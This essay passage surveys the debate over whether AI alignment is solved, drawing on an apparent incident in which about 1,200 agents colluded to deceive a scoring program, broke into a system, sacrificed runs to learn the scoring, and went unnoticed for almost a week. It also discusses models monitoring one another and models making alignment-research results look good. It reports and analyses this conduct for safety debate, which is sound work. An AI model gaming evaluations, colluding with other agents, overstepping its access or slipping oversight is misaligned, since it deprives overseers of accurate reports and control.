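OpenAI says its models took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", a description that suggests no larger purpose. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were trying to deceive the scoring program and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Greenblatt sees no sign that the models he used have coherent goals of their own. On this reading, the agents were too eager to do well on their tasks, which is no evidence that a machine will one day try to seize power.

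Alexander answers that misalignment was always going to look like this. In the best-known thought experiment about misalignment, somebody tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the whole world into paperclips. That AI also pursues only its assigned task. Alexander is right that an agent can do enormous harm without any ambition of its own. But he also reports the policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and one that has escaped and is acting to evade human control. The agents in July misbehaved, but evading human control after an escape would take a longer-lasting aim than passing an exercise.

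The agents also didn't stick strictly to their own tasks. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail, so that the others could learn how the scoring worked. One reasoned that passing on its findings wouldn't help it but would be "altruistic". Training may have caused this by rewarding cooperation in other settings. But helping peers cheat is very different from wanting power, and the agents did observe some limits, though very unevenly. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset from a system they had broken into, another vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first dropped the idea.

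The computer scientist Boaz Barak's main reason for hope is the absence of hidden goals. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he argues that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough for the higher stakes. Because models show little scheming or collusion, people can use some models to monitor others and keep improving alignment after the work becomes too much for human reviewers. Barak calls this perhaps the most important good news on safety so far, and adds that people need to keep checking whether it still holds. Four months later, about 1,200 agents colluded. This weakens his point but doesn't refute it, because the agents colluded openly, in readable English, and weren't monitoring one another at the time.

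Optimists and pessimists agree more about the future than about the present. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned", but he titled his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, he says, many current methods will no longer work the same way. He therefore accepts that success when the stakes are low doesn't guarantee success when they are high, which makes failure at low stakes look even worse.

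Leike argues that people need only build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. That AI can then work on the harder problem of aligning superhuman AI. Greenblatt thinks the faults of present models do the most harm in alignment research, because it is conceptual, open-ended and hard to check. He finds models sloppiest, and most inclined to make the result look good, on that sort of work. Barak also rejects waiting for AI to solve the problem, because companies will be giving AI more dangerous work in the meantime.

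A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* adds that human science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes. If ten independent reviewers each miss a flaw one time in five, all ten will miss it about once in ten million times, but if the reviewers are ten copies of one model with the same blind spot, all ten will still miss it one time in five. Readers of the report by Wijk and colleagues noticed something similar, on a small scale, in the Hugging Face investigation. An AI analyst described an agent's deceptive code submission without making clear that it was malicious, and a second, asked to check, said the first might have made it sound too worrying. The investigators found no sign that either was covering for the agent.

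All this supports the claim that present methods won't suffice at much higher stakes. Future methods still might, because developers can learn from failures along the way. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes this as a central disagreement. Companies have released models in many small steps, so researchers such as Leike expect to adjust their safeguards as they go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fears there won't be enough time for that.

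Learning from failures also depends on noticing them. OpenAI's agents were loose for almost a week before anyone caught them, and Cotra thinks they weren't trying very hard to hide.
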